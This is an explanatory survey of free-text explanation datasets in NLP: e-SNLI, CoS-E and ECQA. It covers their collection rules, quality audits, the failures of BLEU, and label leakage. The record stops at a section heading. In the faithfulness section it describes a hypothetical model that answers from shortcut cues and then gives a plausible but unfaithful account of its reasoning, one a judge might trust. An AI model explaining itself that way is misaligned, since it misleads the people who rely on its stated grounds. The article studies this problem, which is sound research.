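# Free-text explanations of model predictions: what they can express, and why their quality is hard to control

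## What free-text explanations are and what can be wrong with them

A free-text explanation is a justification, written in ordinary sentences, of why an input received a particular label. The input may be a pair of sentences, a multiple-choice question, or a claim to check, and the label is the category or answer that a person or program assigned to it. Researchers in natural language processing collect these explanations from people and train language models to write them, mainly because a label alone gives users little help in deciding whether to rely on it. Many papers use "rationale" or "natural language explanation" for the same thing.

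People who write free-text explanations can give any reason they can put into words, including facts that are not in the input. They can also leave out part of the argument or give a reason that another writer would not accept. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 datasets of human explanations, describes this as a trade-off.

### Two tasks and three forms of explanation

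Much of the research uses one of two tasks. In natural language inference (NLI), a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, built the best-known NLI dataset, SNLI, with about 570,000 pairs. They showed paid online workers the caption of a photo, without the photo, and asked them to write one new caption that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", their instructions suggested "There are animals outdoors" (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (neutral) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (contradiction). For about a tenth of the pairs, four more workers then each chose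 a label. A label with at least three of the five votes, counting the original writer's, became the gold label, which the dataset treats as correct.

The other task is multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. *CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) contains 12,247 questions with five possible answers each. Workers started from a concept such as "river" and three places associated with it, and had to write a question that fitted only one of the places. One worker asked where on a river a person could catch water in an upright cup on a sunny day. The answer is a waterfall, and the wrong options include a bridge and a valley. Answering correctly requires knowing that water drops through the air at a waterfall, which is not stated in the question.

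Wiegreffe and Marasović sort explanations into three forms and illustrate two of them with one NLI pair. The premise is "A white race dog wearing the number eight runs on the track", the hypothesis is "A white race dog runs around his yard", and the gold label is contradiction.

A highlight consists of words or passages selected from the input. Here it might pick out "track" and "yard". Those words are relevant, but they don't explain why a track and a yard conflict, so the reader has to know that already. The free-text explanation, "A race track is not usually in someone's yard", supplies that knowledge.

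A structured explanation is also written in natural language, but its form is restricted. Annotators may have to build a chain of facts, follow fixed inference rules or use certain phrases from the input. In WorldTree, a collection of school science questions with explanations, a chain has 6.3 facts on average.

Free text is easier to read than highlights, and it can also express things that highlights cannot. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), who added free-text explanations to the SNLI dataset in *e-SNLI*, describe a hypothetical system that extracts the words "person", "woman", "mountain" and "outdoors" as its justification. Those four words don't show whether the system has learned that a woman is a person or that a person is a woman, or whether it matched "mountain" with "outdoors". Some labels also give annotators nothing to highlight. A comment counts as free of personal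 attacks because it has no offensive content, and Wiegreffe and Marasović point out that annotators cannot highlight an absence.

### The trade-off and the evidence for it

The expressivity of a form of explanation is the range of reasons it can state. Wiegreffe and Marasović call this the merit of free text, but add that it can come with "underspecification and inconsistency due to the difficulty of quality control". They cite the makers of two datasets on this difficulty. Camburu and colleagues wrote that in crowdsourcing it is "difficult to control the quality of free-form annotations". Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), who collected the CoS-E explanations for CommonsenseQA, made almost the same remark about "open-ended annotations" in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*.

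That is weak support for a general claim. Both remarks introduce a list of automatic checks, such as a minimum number of words, and neither compares free text with another form or counts how many explanations were incomplete or in conflict. Still, it is easy to see why quality is hard to control in free text. A program can confirm that a highlight consists of words from the input and measure how far two highlights overlap. It can also confirm that a sentence is long enough and not copied from the premise, but those checks do not establish that the sentence is a reason. Highlights have quality problems too. Wiegreffe and Marasović report that existing human highlights often do not contain enough to justify the label. The claim that quality is harder to control in free text *because* free text can express more is therefore best read as a hypothesis, and testing it would require separate definitions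 of the two faults it refers to.

### Underspecification

An explanation is underspecified if it leaves out so much that it fits several labels, or several ways of reaching the same label. Camburu and colleagues give the standard example, "A woman is a person". It explains equally well why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and why it contradicts "There is no person in the park". The explanation is true and relevant in both cases, but a reader who sees it alone cannot tell which label it explains. A writer could have removed the ambiguity in the second case by adding that a park with a woman in it cannot be empty of people.

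The race-dog explanation also has gaps. The writer does not mention that it depends on both sentences describing the same dog at the same moment. Bowman and colleagues discuss this problem using one sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific and another about a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The pair is a contradiction if both describe the same boat, but neutral if they might describe different ones. The word "usually" leaves another gap, because if race tracks are only *usually* somewhere other than a yard, the hypothesis is unlikely, whereas the SNLI instructions called for captions that were definitely false. Most readers fill both gaps without noticing, so people who judge explanations by eye tend to miss them.

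One way to measure underspecification is to test whether a model can predict the label from the explanation without the input. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, trained a language model to do this with human explanations; for CoS-E, they also gave it the answer choices. The model predicted the correct label for 97.67% of the e-SNLI explanations but only 68.63% of those in the five-answer version of CoS-E. A second model that was also given the input was about one percentage point more accurate on e-SNLI and twelve points more accurate on CoS-E.

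The large gap between the datasets does not show that the CoS-E explanations are bad. Writers for e-SNLI were told to produce sentences that make sense without the premise and hypothesis, but writers for CoS-E were given no such instruction. "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time" is a reasonable reply to the question of what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends. Wiegreffe and Marasović warn against treating self-contained wording as a requirement for every valid explanation. A high score can also mislead, since a writer who repeats the correct answer makes the label very easy to recover while explaining nothing.

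### Inconsistency, and how researchers measure agreement

Explanations are inconsistent when they differ or conflict where one would expect them to agree. Inconsistency arises in three situations, which need different remedies.

- **Between people.** Two annotators explain the same label for the same input differently. They may contradict each other, or they may have picked two good reasons out of several.
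- **Within one person.** The same annotator gives one reason today and another next month, or demands a full argument for one item and accepts a fragment for a similar one.
- **Within one model.** A system relies on "a woman is a person" for one input and on its denial for another. The conflict can also sit inside a single explanation: *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) lists, as one quality of a good explanation, that no step contradicts another.

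Conflict within a model is the only kind that is always a defect. Different people's explanations may differ because a label has more than one justification, but the usual way of collecting data hides these differences. Rajani and colleagues collected one explanation per question. Camburu and colleagues collected one for each training pair and three for each pair in the smaller validation and test sets, so researchers can compare different writers' explanations of the same pair only in those two sets.

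Researchers often compare texts with BLEU, a score that Papineni, Roukos and colleagues introduced for machine translation in *BLEU* (2002). It counts how many of the single words and short word sequences in a text also occur in one or more reference texts, and it penalizes texts that are too short. Scores run from 0 to 100, or from 0 to 1 in some papers. Similar wording is a poor guide to whether two texts share the same reasoning. "Dogs race at stadiums, not at home" makes nearly the same point as the race-track sentence but shares almost no word sequences with it. Deleting "not" from the race-track sentence reverses its meaning but leaves eight of its nine words in place.

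Camburu and colleagues ran into this problem when they used BLEU to score explanations. The third human explanation for each test pair scored 22.51 against the other two, and explanations from one of their models scored 22.40 against the same references. Yet when they read the model's explanations for those of the first 100 test pairs that it had labelled correctly, they judged only about 35% of them correct. They concluded that BLEU was not reliable for the task and turned to human evaluation.

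For labels and ratings there is a better tool. Annotators who guess will sometimes agree by luck, so agreement coefficients subtract the agreement that chance would produce. The kappa coefficients (Cohen's for two annotators, Fleiss's for more) have the form

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ the rate expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Krippendorff's alpha, a related coefficient that starts from disagreement, also copes with missing answers. Bowman and colleagues report a Fleiss's kappa of 0.70 for the labels in SNLI. With three labels about equally common, pₑ is close to one third, so two annotators picked at random agreed on roughly 80% of the pairs. All five agreed on only 58.3%. Kappa was lowest for the neutral label, at 0.60.

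These coefficients require categories, which free text doesn't have. Someone must first sort the explanations into types or rate them on a scale, and the coefficient then measures agreement about the sorting or rating. A high kappa for labels also doesn't show whether the annotators had the same reasons for choosing them.

### What human explanations are for

How much a fault matters depends on what the explanations are for. Wiegreffe and Marasović distinguish three uses: as an extra training signal to improve a model's performance on the task, as examples for training a model to explain its own predictions, and as a standard for evaluating the explanations a model produces.

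Underspecification does the most damage when explanations are used as an extra training signal, because a model cannot learn from a step that the writer left out. Highlights in medicine have a similar problem. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text classification models?* (2025) reports that models trained to identify the site of a cancer from human highlights alone did far worse than models trained on the full reports. The paper finds this unsurprising, since the highlights covered about 4% of the text on average and many were only a few words long. Because the rest of the report was removed, the result is better evidence of how little the highlights contain than of what they would add to a complete report.

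A model trained to imitate human explanations learns to omit what their writers omitted. Inconsistency also degrades its training, whether between writers or within one writer's explanations. If one writer spells out every step and another stops at the first, the model gets conflicting examples of what a complete explanation looks like.

When human explanations are used as the standard for evaluating a model's explanations, the main danger is that people explain the same item differently, but each item has only one gold explanation. A model may give a good reason that the annotator did not choose, and Wiegreffe and Marasović note that the comparison then penalises the model unfairly. Collecting several explanations per item reduces the problem but cannot remove it, because nobody knows when the list of good reasons is complete.

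All three uses also shift what is being explained, because annotators explain why a label is *correct*. Camburu and colleagues gave their workers the gold label along with each pair. Rajani and colleagues gave theirs the correct answer and asked, "Why is the predicted output the most appropriate answer?", although no model had predicted anything. An annotator who doubts the label still has to argue for it, and Wiegreffe and Marasović think the result may then be little more than a guess. They recommend that the same person choose the label and explain it.

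A model's explanation should account for the model's own *prediction*, even if that prediction is wrong. If a model labels the race-dog pair neutral, an excellent argument for contradiction does not explain why it chose that label.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two standards for explanations. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. In work on datasets, plausibility usually means how well readers think the explanation supports the label.

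An explanation can easily be plausible but unfaithful, or the reverse. Camburu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a network given only the hypothesis labels 67% of SNLI test pairs correctly. Words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" occur mostly in contradictions, and the network learns this pattern. Suppose a model that relies on such cues also learns to write explanations in the style of human annotators. It might answer "contradiction" because of one word, then give a plausible but unfaithful explanation of why the two scenes cannot both be real. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that this combination may be the worst case when the stakes are high, such as when a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation for the model's actual grounds.

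Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who already understood how the model reasons would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users do not show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and would make fewer mistakes, although the highlights give no information about how the system reached its answers. Inconsistent explanations of the same model are more informative. Jacovi and Goldberg find that many tests assume a method is unfaithful if it explains similar inputs with similar outputs in different ways. Such a test cannot prove that a method *is* faithful without checking a vast number of cases.

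Researchers still sometimes blur this distinction. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* defines faithfulness as support from the model's actual computation "or the provided evidence", but an explanation could agree with all the evidence and have no connection to the computation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) keeps the two standards apart and describes faithfulness as an open validation problem. Since nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, researchers measure faithfulness through proxies, and their conclusions can change with the proxy, the task and the model.

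## e-SNLI: half a million explanations written under strict rules

e-SNLI is by far the largest free-text dataset in Wiegreffe and Marasović's review. Camburu and colleagues gave their writers many more rules than CoS-E's writers had, so the dataset shows how far rules can solve the quality problem. They recruited the writers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, and asked them why each pair of sentences had its label.

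### Highlighting first, then writing

Each worker saw a premise, a hypothesis and the gold label. Before writing anything, the worker had to highlight the words that seemed essential to the label, under rules that differed by label:

- **Entailment:** at least one word in the premise.
- **Contradiction:** at least one word in the premise and one in the hypothesis.
- **Neutral:** at least one word in the hypothesis and none in the premise.

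The rule against highlighting the premise in neutral pairs was meant to prevent a mistake. Camburu's thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), reports that workers explaining these pairs tended to pick out details of the premise that were missing from the hypothesis, whereas a pair is neutral because the hypothesis contains something the premise does not support. The rule directed workers to the hypothesis, but it also made the highlights for neutral pairs useless as explanations in their own right. Wiegreffe and Marasović regard these highlights as a by-product of collecting the free-text explanations.

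The worker then wrote a sentence using the highlighted words. A program in the browser rejected the sentence if it had fewer than three tokens (words or punctuation marks) or copied the premise or hypothesis. At least half of the highlighted words had to appear with the same spelling. Camburu and colleagues did not require all of them because that might have led to ungrammatical sentences. The sentence also had to include some words that were not highlighted, since an explanation has to connect the key words.

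A browser check could not enforce the other instructions. Workers were told to focus on what was not obvious and to write sentences that made sense without the premise and hypothesis. Camburu and colleagues preferred "Anyone can knit, not just women" to "It cannot be inferred they are women". Workers had to justify every part of the hypothesis that was not in the premise when the label was entailment, but one good argument was enough for the other two labels.

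The procedure worked well in one of the published examples. The premise is "An adult dressed in black holds a stick", the hypothesis is "An adult is walking away, empty-handed", and the worker explained the contradiction with "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed". The explanation connects the two sentences through the hands, which they mention only in the word "empty-handed". But if the worker had highlighted "stick" and "empty-handed", the string "stick empty-handed purple" would also have passed every browser check.

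### The template filter

Some workers satisfied the rules quickly by pasting both sentences into a stock phrase such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]". Camburu and colleagues considered these explanations uninformative, since a program could have produced them. They listed such templates, 56 by Wiegreffe and Marasović's count, and searched the whole dataset for them.

The search used edit distance, the number of characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. A program filled each template with the sentences of the pair and compared the result with the worker's explanation. If the distance was under 10, Camburu and colleagues discarded the explanation and collected a new one. They replaced more than 60,000 explanations this way, 11% of the total.

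The filter catches little beyond near-copies. Another published example has the premise "A man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck" and the hypothesis "A man is touching a truck". The worker wrote "Man leans over a pickup truck implies that he is touching it". This is close in content to the banned "[premise] implies [hypothesis]" and doesn't explain why leaning over a truck involves touching it. It passed the filter because the worker left out the orange vest and shortened the end, which made it more than 20 characters shorter than the filled-in template. Some copying also remained in the dataset. *NILE* (2020), which trained models on e-SNLI, dropped every training example whose explanation contained the entire premise or hypothesis and kept about 532,000 of roughly 550,000.

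### Defending someone else's label

Bowman and colleagues put only about a tenth of SNLI's pairs to a vote. The vote confirmed the label that the writer of the hypothesis was asked to illustrate for 91.2% of those pairs, produced a different label for 6.8% and gave no majority for 2.0%. The other pairs kept the writer's label unchecked, so most of the labels that the workers had to defend had never been verified. If the unchecked pairs are similar, a vote would not have confirmed the labels of about 45,000 of them, and each of those pairs has an explanation written to justify its label.

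Even a confirmed label can be doubtful. One SNLI premise describes a smiling woman in costume holding an umbrella, and the hypothesis adds that she is happy and dressed as a fairy. Three of the five annotators chose neutral, one entailment and one contradiction. An e-SNLI worker who agreed with either dissenter would still have had to argue for neutral. The resulting explanation might be weak, and a reader could not tell whether the worker had been careless or had disagreed with the label.

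When the same person cannot both label an example and explain the label, Wiegreffe and Marasović suggest asking the explainer whether they agree with the label. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), annotators chose their own labels and explained them.

### An audit of 1,000 explanations

To measure the quality of the dataset, Camburu and colleagues graded a random sample of 1,000 explanations between 0 and 1. Template-like explanations counted as wrong. An explanation that gave only k of the n required arguments scored k/n. They graded their models' explanations the same way. In one example, the premise describes three young men in hoods facing the camera, and the hypothesis is "Three hood wearing people pose for a picture". A model explained the entailment by stating that three young men are people, which is one of three necessary arguments, so the explanation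 scored 0.33.

The error rate was 9.62% overall, 19.55% for entailment, 7.26% for neutral and 9.38% for contradiction. Because explanations could earn partial scores, these figures measure the average shortfall from full marks. An error rate of 20% could mean that a fifth of the explanations scored zero, or that three fifths of them each lacked one of three arguments.

Camburu and colleagues give two reasons for the poor result on entailment. Workers gained by writing less, so they often gave only one argument. In many entailment pairs, the hypothesis is also little more than a piece of the premise, and workers just repeated it. If the premise is "Men in hats play cards" and the hypothesis is "Men play cards", there is almost nothing to explain. According to the thesis, repetition in such cases is not strictly an error, but it is counted as one because the worker could still have phrased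 it as an argument.

The grading rule also contributes to the gap. According to the thesis, partial scores applied only to entailment. This has a logical basis, since a hypothesis is entailed only if all of its parts follow, whereas one unsupported detail makes it neutral and one conflict makes it a contradiction. A worker who always stopped after one good argument would therefore lose marks only on entailment. *e-ViL* (2021), which reused the explanations with photographs in place of the premises, also found the largest share of low-quality explanations in entailment.

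The published error rates are inconsistent. SNLI's three labels are about equally common, so the total should be close to the plain average of the three rates, 12.06%. For the total to be 9.62%, entailment pairs could have made up at most 19% of the sample, and a random sample of 1,000 would practically never be that lopsided. The thesis repeats the figures without comment. If the per-label rates are right, the dataset's error rate is nearer 12% than 10%. The thesis also describes the grading as Camburu's own work and reports no second grader, so we don't know how far another reader would have agreed. *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?* (2021) later applied a stricter, logical standard to e-SNLI and two other datasets, and far fewer explanations met it.

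The paper's average number of explanations per worker is almost certainly also a misprint. Camburu and colleagues report that 6,325 workers wrote an average of 860 explanations each, with a standard deviation of 403. That would make 5.4 million explanations, about nine times as many as the dataset contains. The thesis gives the average as 86, which yields 544,000, close to the number of training pairs.

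The correction matters because Wiegreffe and Marasović cite the figure of 860 as a sign that too few people wrote too much, which lets models pick up the habits of individual writers. An average of 86 sounds harmless, but the standard deviation is nearly five times as large, so the work must have been very unevenly spread. For an explanation picked at random, the expected output of its writer is the mean plus the variance divided by the mean:

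86 + 403² / 86 ≈ 1,975 explanations.

The worry about dominant writers therefore survives the correction, and on these figures it is more serious than the misprint suggested.

### What BLEU missed

Camburu and colleagues next trained models to write explanations of their own. Their first system was a recurrent network, a common design at the time, that turned the premise and hypothesis into a list of numbers and predicted a label from it. A second network then wrote an explanation word by word, starting from the same numbers and the predicted label. They trained the two together by minimising a weighted sum of the errors,

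L = αL(label) + (1 − α)L(explanation),

and chose α = 0.6 because it gave the best label accuracy. Explaining cost almost nothing in accuracy, which was 83.96% compared with 84.01% for the same network without explanations.

They also built two systems that worked in the opposite order, with one network writing an explanation and a separate network predicting the label from that explanation alone. One of the two systems used attention, which let the first network draw on individual words of the two sentences as it wrote.

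| System | Label accuracy | BLEU | Correct explanations where the label was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict, then explain | 83.96% | 22.40 | 34.68% |
| Explain, then predict | 81.59% | 24.14 | 49.80% |
| Explain, then predict, with attention | 81.71% | 27.58 | 64.27% |

The last column comes from grading the first 100 test examples by hand. For the first system, 80 of the 100 labels were right.

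BLEU ranked the three systems in the same order as the hand grading did, but it was misleading when comparing the systems with people. The first system scored about the same as the human explanations, which scored 22.51, and the attention system scored considerably higher. Yet about two thirds of the first system's explanations and about one third of the attention system's were wrong, compared with roughly a tenth of the human explanations checked in the audit.

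A single item shows how this can happen. The documentation page *e-SNLI to DeepA2* reproduces a neutral pair in which the premise describes a choir singing in a church and the hypothesis is "The church has cracks in the ceiling". Two of the three human explanations are "Not all churches have cracks in the ceiling". The other is "There is no indication that there are cracks in the ceiling of the church". BLEU is calculated as

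BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4),

where pₙ is the share of a text's n-word sequences that also occur in a reference, and BP is a penalty for being too short. Scored against the other two, and ignoring capitals and punctuation, the explanation that begins "There is no indication" has precisions of 4/14, 3/13, 2/12 and 1/11. Its BLEU score is 17.8 out of 100. Now take the false sentence "All churches have cracks in the ceiling". Every word sequence in it occurs in the references, and it loses points only for being one word short. It scores 86.7.

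Later work still used BLEU. *WT5?!* (2020), which trained a much larger language model to explain its predictions, adopted it for e-SNLI and credited Camburu and colleagues with proposing it. In *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?*, Schuff, Yang and colleagues (2021) compared BLEU with human opinion on a larger scale. They showed crowdworkers explanations of 100 test pairs from seven models, along with the human originals, and collected 500 ratings of each. The models' BLEU scores ran from 18.84 to 29.01. The lowest- and highest-scoring models did not differ significantly on any of the four criteria, which were correct label, correct explanation, correct grammar and use of common sense. Raters did judge one model's explanations correct significantly more often than those of two models whose BLEU scores were about seven points lower. Higher BLEU may well go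 with better explanations to some extent, but a lead of several points is weak evidence that one model explains better than another.

Explanations from recent language models score far lower but can still be useful. In *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?*, Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues (2025) had four of these models explain 840 e-SNLI pairs. Their average BLEU scores against the human explanations were between about 3 and 5 out of 100. Adding the models' explanations to the input of smaller classifiers nevertheless made those classifiers more accurate.

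### Reading the label off the explanation

The systems that explained first relied on a second network that predicted the label from the explanation alone. Given human explanations, this network was right 96.83% of the time, compared with 84% for the ordinary network, which saw the premise and hypothesis.

Part of this follows from the instruction to write self-contained sentences. But a reader can often name the label from the phrasing alone, without following the reasoning, a problem called label leakage. "Not all" and "doesn't mean" signal neutral, "implies" signals entailment, and "cannot … at the same time" signals contradiction, whatever words come in between.

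The hand grading suggests that the explain-then-predict systems got many of their correct labels through leakage. These systems predicted the label from the explanation alone, yet among the examples they labeled correctly, only 49.80% of the explanations were correct, or 64.27% with attention. So the second network frequently got the right label from a wrong explanation. In one example, the premise has three firefighters coming out of a subway station, and the hypothesis has them putting out a fire inside it. The system wrote that the fact that they "are putting out of a subway station" doesn't imply that they are putting out a fire. Camburu and colleagues gave this explanation a score of 0, but "doesn't imply" is enough to produce the correct label, neutral. They had hoped that explaining first would give more assurance that correct labels rest on the right reasons, but given these figures,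 that assurance is fairly weak.

Writing a *correct* explanation is much harder than producing the right phrasing. Camburu and colleagues trained one network to predict labels from the hypothesis alone and another to write explanations from it. The first network labelled 66 of the first 100 test examples correctly, while the second network's explanations scored only 6.83 out of 100. On MultiNLI, a dataset with more varied text, their predict-then-explain system labelled 57.16% of the pairs correctly. In a sample of 100, only 1.92% of the explanations that came with a correct label were correct, and most of the others were nonsense or off topic. Requiring a model to explain its predictions can expose its reliance on shortcuts, provided that somebody reads the content of the explanations.

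Leakage also complicates claims about how useful human explanations are. In an experiment by Dhaini and colleagues, human explanations raised the average accuracy of four classifiers by about 29 percentage points, while explanations from GPT-4o mini raised it by 17 to 19. But Dhaini and colleagues had told the language models not to reveal or hint at the label, and the e-SNLI workers had received no such instruction. Some of the human advantage may therefore come from explanations that reveal the label.

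### Are templates a fault?

Even after 11% of the e-SNLI explanations were replaced, most still followed one of 28 patterns. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) identified these patterns in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations* and used them to make a model contradict itself. Thirteen are for entailment ("X is a type of Y"), six for neutral ("not all X are Y") and nine for contradiction ("X is the opposite of Y"). They stressed that nobody had required these patterns and called them "a natural consequence of the task".

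This seems inconsistent with the earlier decision to discard template-like explanations as uninformative. Wiegreffe and Marasović ask how the 28 remaining templates differ from the 56 banned ones, and whether using templates is a flaw at all.

The banned templates differ from the surviving ones mainly in what fills their gaps. The banned ones take the whole premise or the whole hypothesis, so "[premise] implies [hypothesis]" only restates the label. In the surviving ones, X and Y stand for the few words that matter. "A dog is a type of animal" picks out the two relevant words and states the relation between them, which is all a reader needs for many pairs. On this view, an explanation is faulty when it lacks a reason, and following a fixed pattern is harmless. Edit distance is then a poor way to find faulty explanations, because it measures how much text a worker copied. The explanation about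 the man leaning over the truck passed even though it gave hardly any reason.

Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend finding out how people explain a task before collecting explanations on a large scale. If a pilot study shows that good explanations naturally share a structure, they would build that structure into the annotation. For NLI, workers might fill in X and Y and choose a relation from a list. A program could then check that each part is present, which it cannot do with free text. Workers could express less this way, though perhaps not much less, since the e-SNLI workers seem to have used little of their freedom.

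It is less certain whether the patterns come from the task. Camburu and colleagues told workers to highlight key words and then link them in a sentence, which favours sentences of the form "X is Y". Workers who gain by finishing quickly also have a reason to reuse a phrase that worked before. Since all of them wrote under the same rules, the dataset can't be used to separate these causes.

Models can also learn these patterns. Wiegreffe and Marasović cite a study in which models trained on e-SNLI produced template-like explanations for a different task, judging whether new information strengthens or weakens a conclusion. They ask the makers of such datasets to document the templates, so that users know a model trained on the data may learn the phrasing along with the reasons.

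## CoS-E and ECQA: the same questions explained twice

CommonsenseQA allows a comparison that e-SNLI does not, because two research teams collected explanations for the same 10,962 questions and correct answers. CoS-E (2019) gave its writers very little guidance, while ECQA (2021) gave its writers a definition of a complete explanation. The comparison is imperfect because the teams also hired different kinds of writers and checked their work differently.

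### A loose request and what it produced

For CoS-E, Rajani and colleagues collected one explanation per question from Mechanical Turk workers. Workers highlighted the relevant words in the question and then wrote a brief explanation of the answer based on them. The browser rejected explanations that had fewer than four words or merely copied part of the question or the options. Rajani and colleagues also deleted explanations that followed a template, such as "[answer] is the only option that is correct", and collected new ones.

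Rajani and colleagues conceded that many explanations were still noisy after these checks, but considered them good enough to train a language model. When other workers saw only an explanation and the answer options, they picked the right answer 52% of the time.

CoS-E exists in two versions, and the second seems to be weaker. CommonsenseQA first had three options per question. A harder version with five options came out shortly before Rajani and colleagues submitted their final paper, and they collected explanations for that as well. Yao, Sen and colleagues (2023) report in *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?* that explanations average about 16 tokens in the first version of CoS-E and 9 in the second. The sentence about eating a hamburger with friends comes from the first version. Most of the later criticism concerns the second, which shares its questions with ECQA.

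*WT5?!* gives examples of the workers' explanations. One question describes a girl who thinks nobody should kiss boys and asks what she thinks boys have. The answer is "cooties", and the explanation is "american horror comedy film directed". *Cooties* is also a 2014 American horror comedy, so the worker probably searched the web for the answer and pasted part of a result. Another question asks where a flower arrangement looks good. The answer is "table", and the explanation is "Table Components BootstrapVue", which looks like the title of a documentation page for web developers.

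The browser checks could not stop this kind of pasting, because the text did not come from the question or the options. But they should have stopped "health complications", the explanation for why people fill a *printer* with ink, because it has only two words and the minimum was four. Wiegreffe and Marasović report that it appears 134 times in the second version, so the minimum cannot have worked throughout that version.

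The most notorious sentence is "Rivers flow trough [sic] valleys", which is given as the explanation for 529 questions. It is true, but it has nothing to do with why a teacher wants no noise in a classroom during a test. "This word is the most relevant" and its variants account for another 522 questions. Together with "health complications", these sentences make up about 11% of the dataset. A program that counted identical explanations would have found nearly all of them.

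Wiegreffe and Marasović think a single worker probably pasted in the rivers sentence. Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, suspect it was a default placeholder. They found it in 119 of the 1,221 development set explanations (9.7%), and it seemed valid for only one question. If the count of 529 covers the whole dataset, the sentence makes up only 4.2% of the training set. The difference matters because CoS-E has no explanations for the official test questions, so researchers usually evaluate on the development set.

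### Scoring against a reference that explains nothing

For *WT5?!*, a team at Google asked Mechanical Turk workers to judge 100 human explanations from each dataset and 100 from the team's largest model. Five workers judged each explanation, which counted as correct if most accepted it. The team also wrote its own explanations for some CommonsenseQA questions and used BLEU to compare them with those in CoS-E.

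| | e-SNLI | CoS-E |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset's human explanations accepted by raters | 78% | 16% |
| Model's explanations accepted by raters | 90% | 30% |
| BLEU of the model's explanations | 33.7 | 5.17 |
| BLEU of separately written human explanations | 22.5 | 0.51 |

For e-SNLI, raters judged whether an explanation explained the relationship between the sentences, while for CoS-E they judged whether it "adequately" explained the answer, which is a stricter standard. The stricter wording may account for some of the gap between 78% and 16%, but probably not much, because an explanation such as "health complications" fails to explain a printer under either wording.

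The comparison within CoS-E does not have this problem, because raters answered the same question about human and model explanations. The model wrote acceptable explanations almost twice as often as the people it had learned from. When asked what one can use to store a book while traveling, it answered "backpack" and explained that "books are often found in backpacks". Even when the team used only 100 CoS-E explanations for training, BLEU stayed about the same, and the team found the model's explanations to be of similar quality. The model probably learned little more than the format from CoS-E and got its knowledge of books and backpacks from its earlier training on web text.

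On BLEU, however, the team's own explanations scored 0.51 out of 100 and the model's scored ten times as much. The team blamed the low quality of the references rather than concluding that its model explained better than people do. It suggested that the model had learned some of the references' accidental features.

The cooties question shows why scores against such references are meaningless. A good explanation would be that cooties are an imaginary disease that children accuse each other of having. This shares no words with the reference, "american horror comedy film directed", so it gets no credit, while a sentence about an American comedy film would get some. On e-SNLI, BLEU was misleading even though the references were mostly sound. In CoS-E, even a perfect measure of similarity in *meaning* would fail, because a text that means the same as the reference would not explain the answer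 either.

Rajani and colleagues reported a BLEU score of 4.1 for their model's explanations and took the low score as a sign that people and language models explain things in very different ways. Poor reference explanations could produce the same score, so it doesn't favor either interpretation.

### ECQA's four requirements

In 2021 Aggarwal, Mandowara and colleagues, in *Explanations for CommonsenseQA*, tried to settle in advance what a complete explanation contains. They set four requirements:

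- Comprehensive: the explanation contains everything needed to explain the answer, including facts that are not in the question.
- Refutation complete: it also explains why each of the other options is wrong or less suitable.
- Minimal: it contains nothing irrelevant or redundant, and in particular nothing that the question already states.
- Coherent: it reads as connected, natural text.

A paragraph is hard to test against these requirements, so Aggarwal and colleagues had the writers list facts first. The list is a set S with two parts, S⁺ for facts that support the correct answer and S⁻ for facts that count against the other options. Each entry should state a single fact. S is minimal if removing any entry would leave some option unexplained. The writers had to include at least one fact for every option and then turn the whole list into a paragraph.

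One question asks where a frisbee in play is likely to be, and the options are outside, park, roof, tree and air. ECQA's explanation gives one fact in support of "air", that a frisbee is a plastic disc designed for skimming through the air, and four facts against the other options. A frisbee can be outside or in a park even when nobody is playing with it, and it can end up on a roof or in a tree *after* play. CoS-E's explanation for the same question is "A frisbee floats on air."

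ECQA's explanation is more informative, but its case against "outside" is weak. A frisbee in play is usually outside, even if it may also be there at other times. The strongest objection to "outside" is that it is less specific than "air". This weakness comes from the question, and the CoS-E worker could avoid it by not mentioning the other options. The ECQA writer had to address them, so a reader can find the doubtful step and dispute it.

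The writers worked for a private firm, where a separate team checked their explanations. Aggarwal and colleagues also made random checks. All questions about the same concept went to the same writer, so that the facts would not contradict each other. However, if that writer misunderstood the concept, the mistake could affect every question about it.

The average question received 2.05 supporting facts and 4.26 opposing ones, or slightly more than one per wrong option. The finished paragraphs average 49.5 words, compared with 6.8 for CoS-E. Aggarwal and colleagues also counted the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs that do not occur in the question or its options. Their figures add up to 13.6 such words per question for ECQA and 2.7 for CoS-E. The count includes irrelevant words, so "American horror comedy film directed" would contribute five.

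### How the judges compared them

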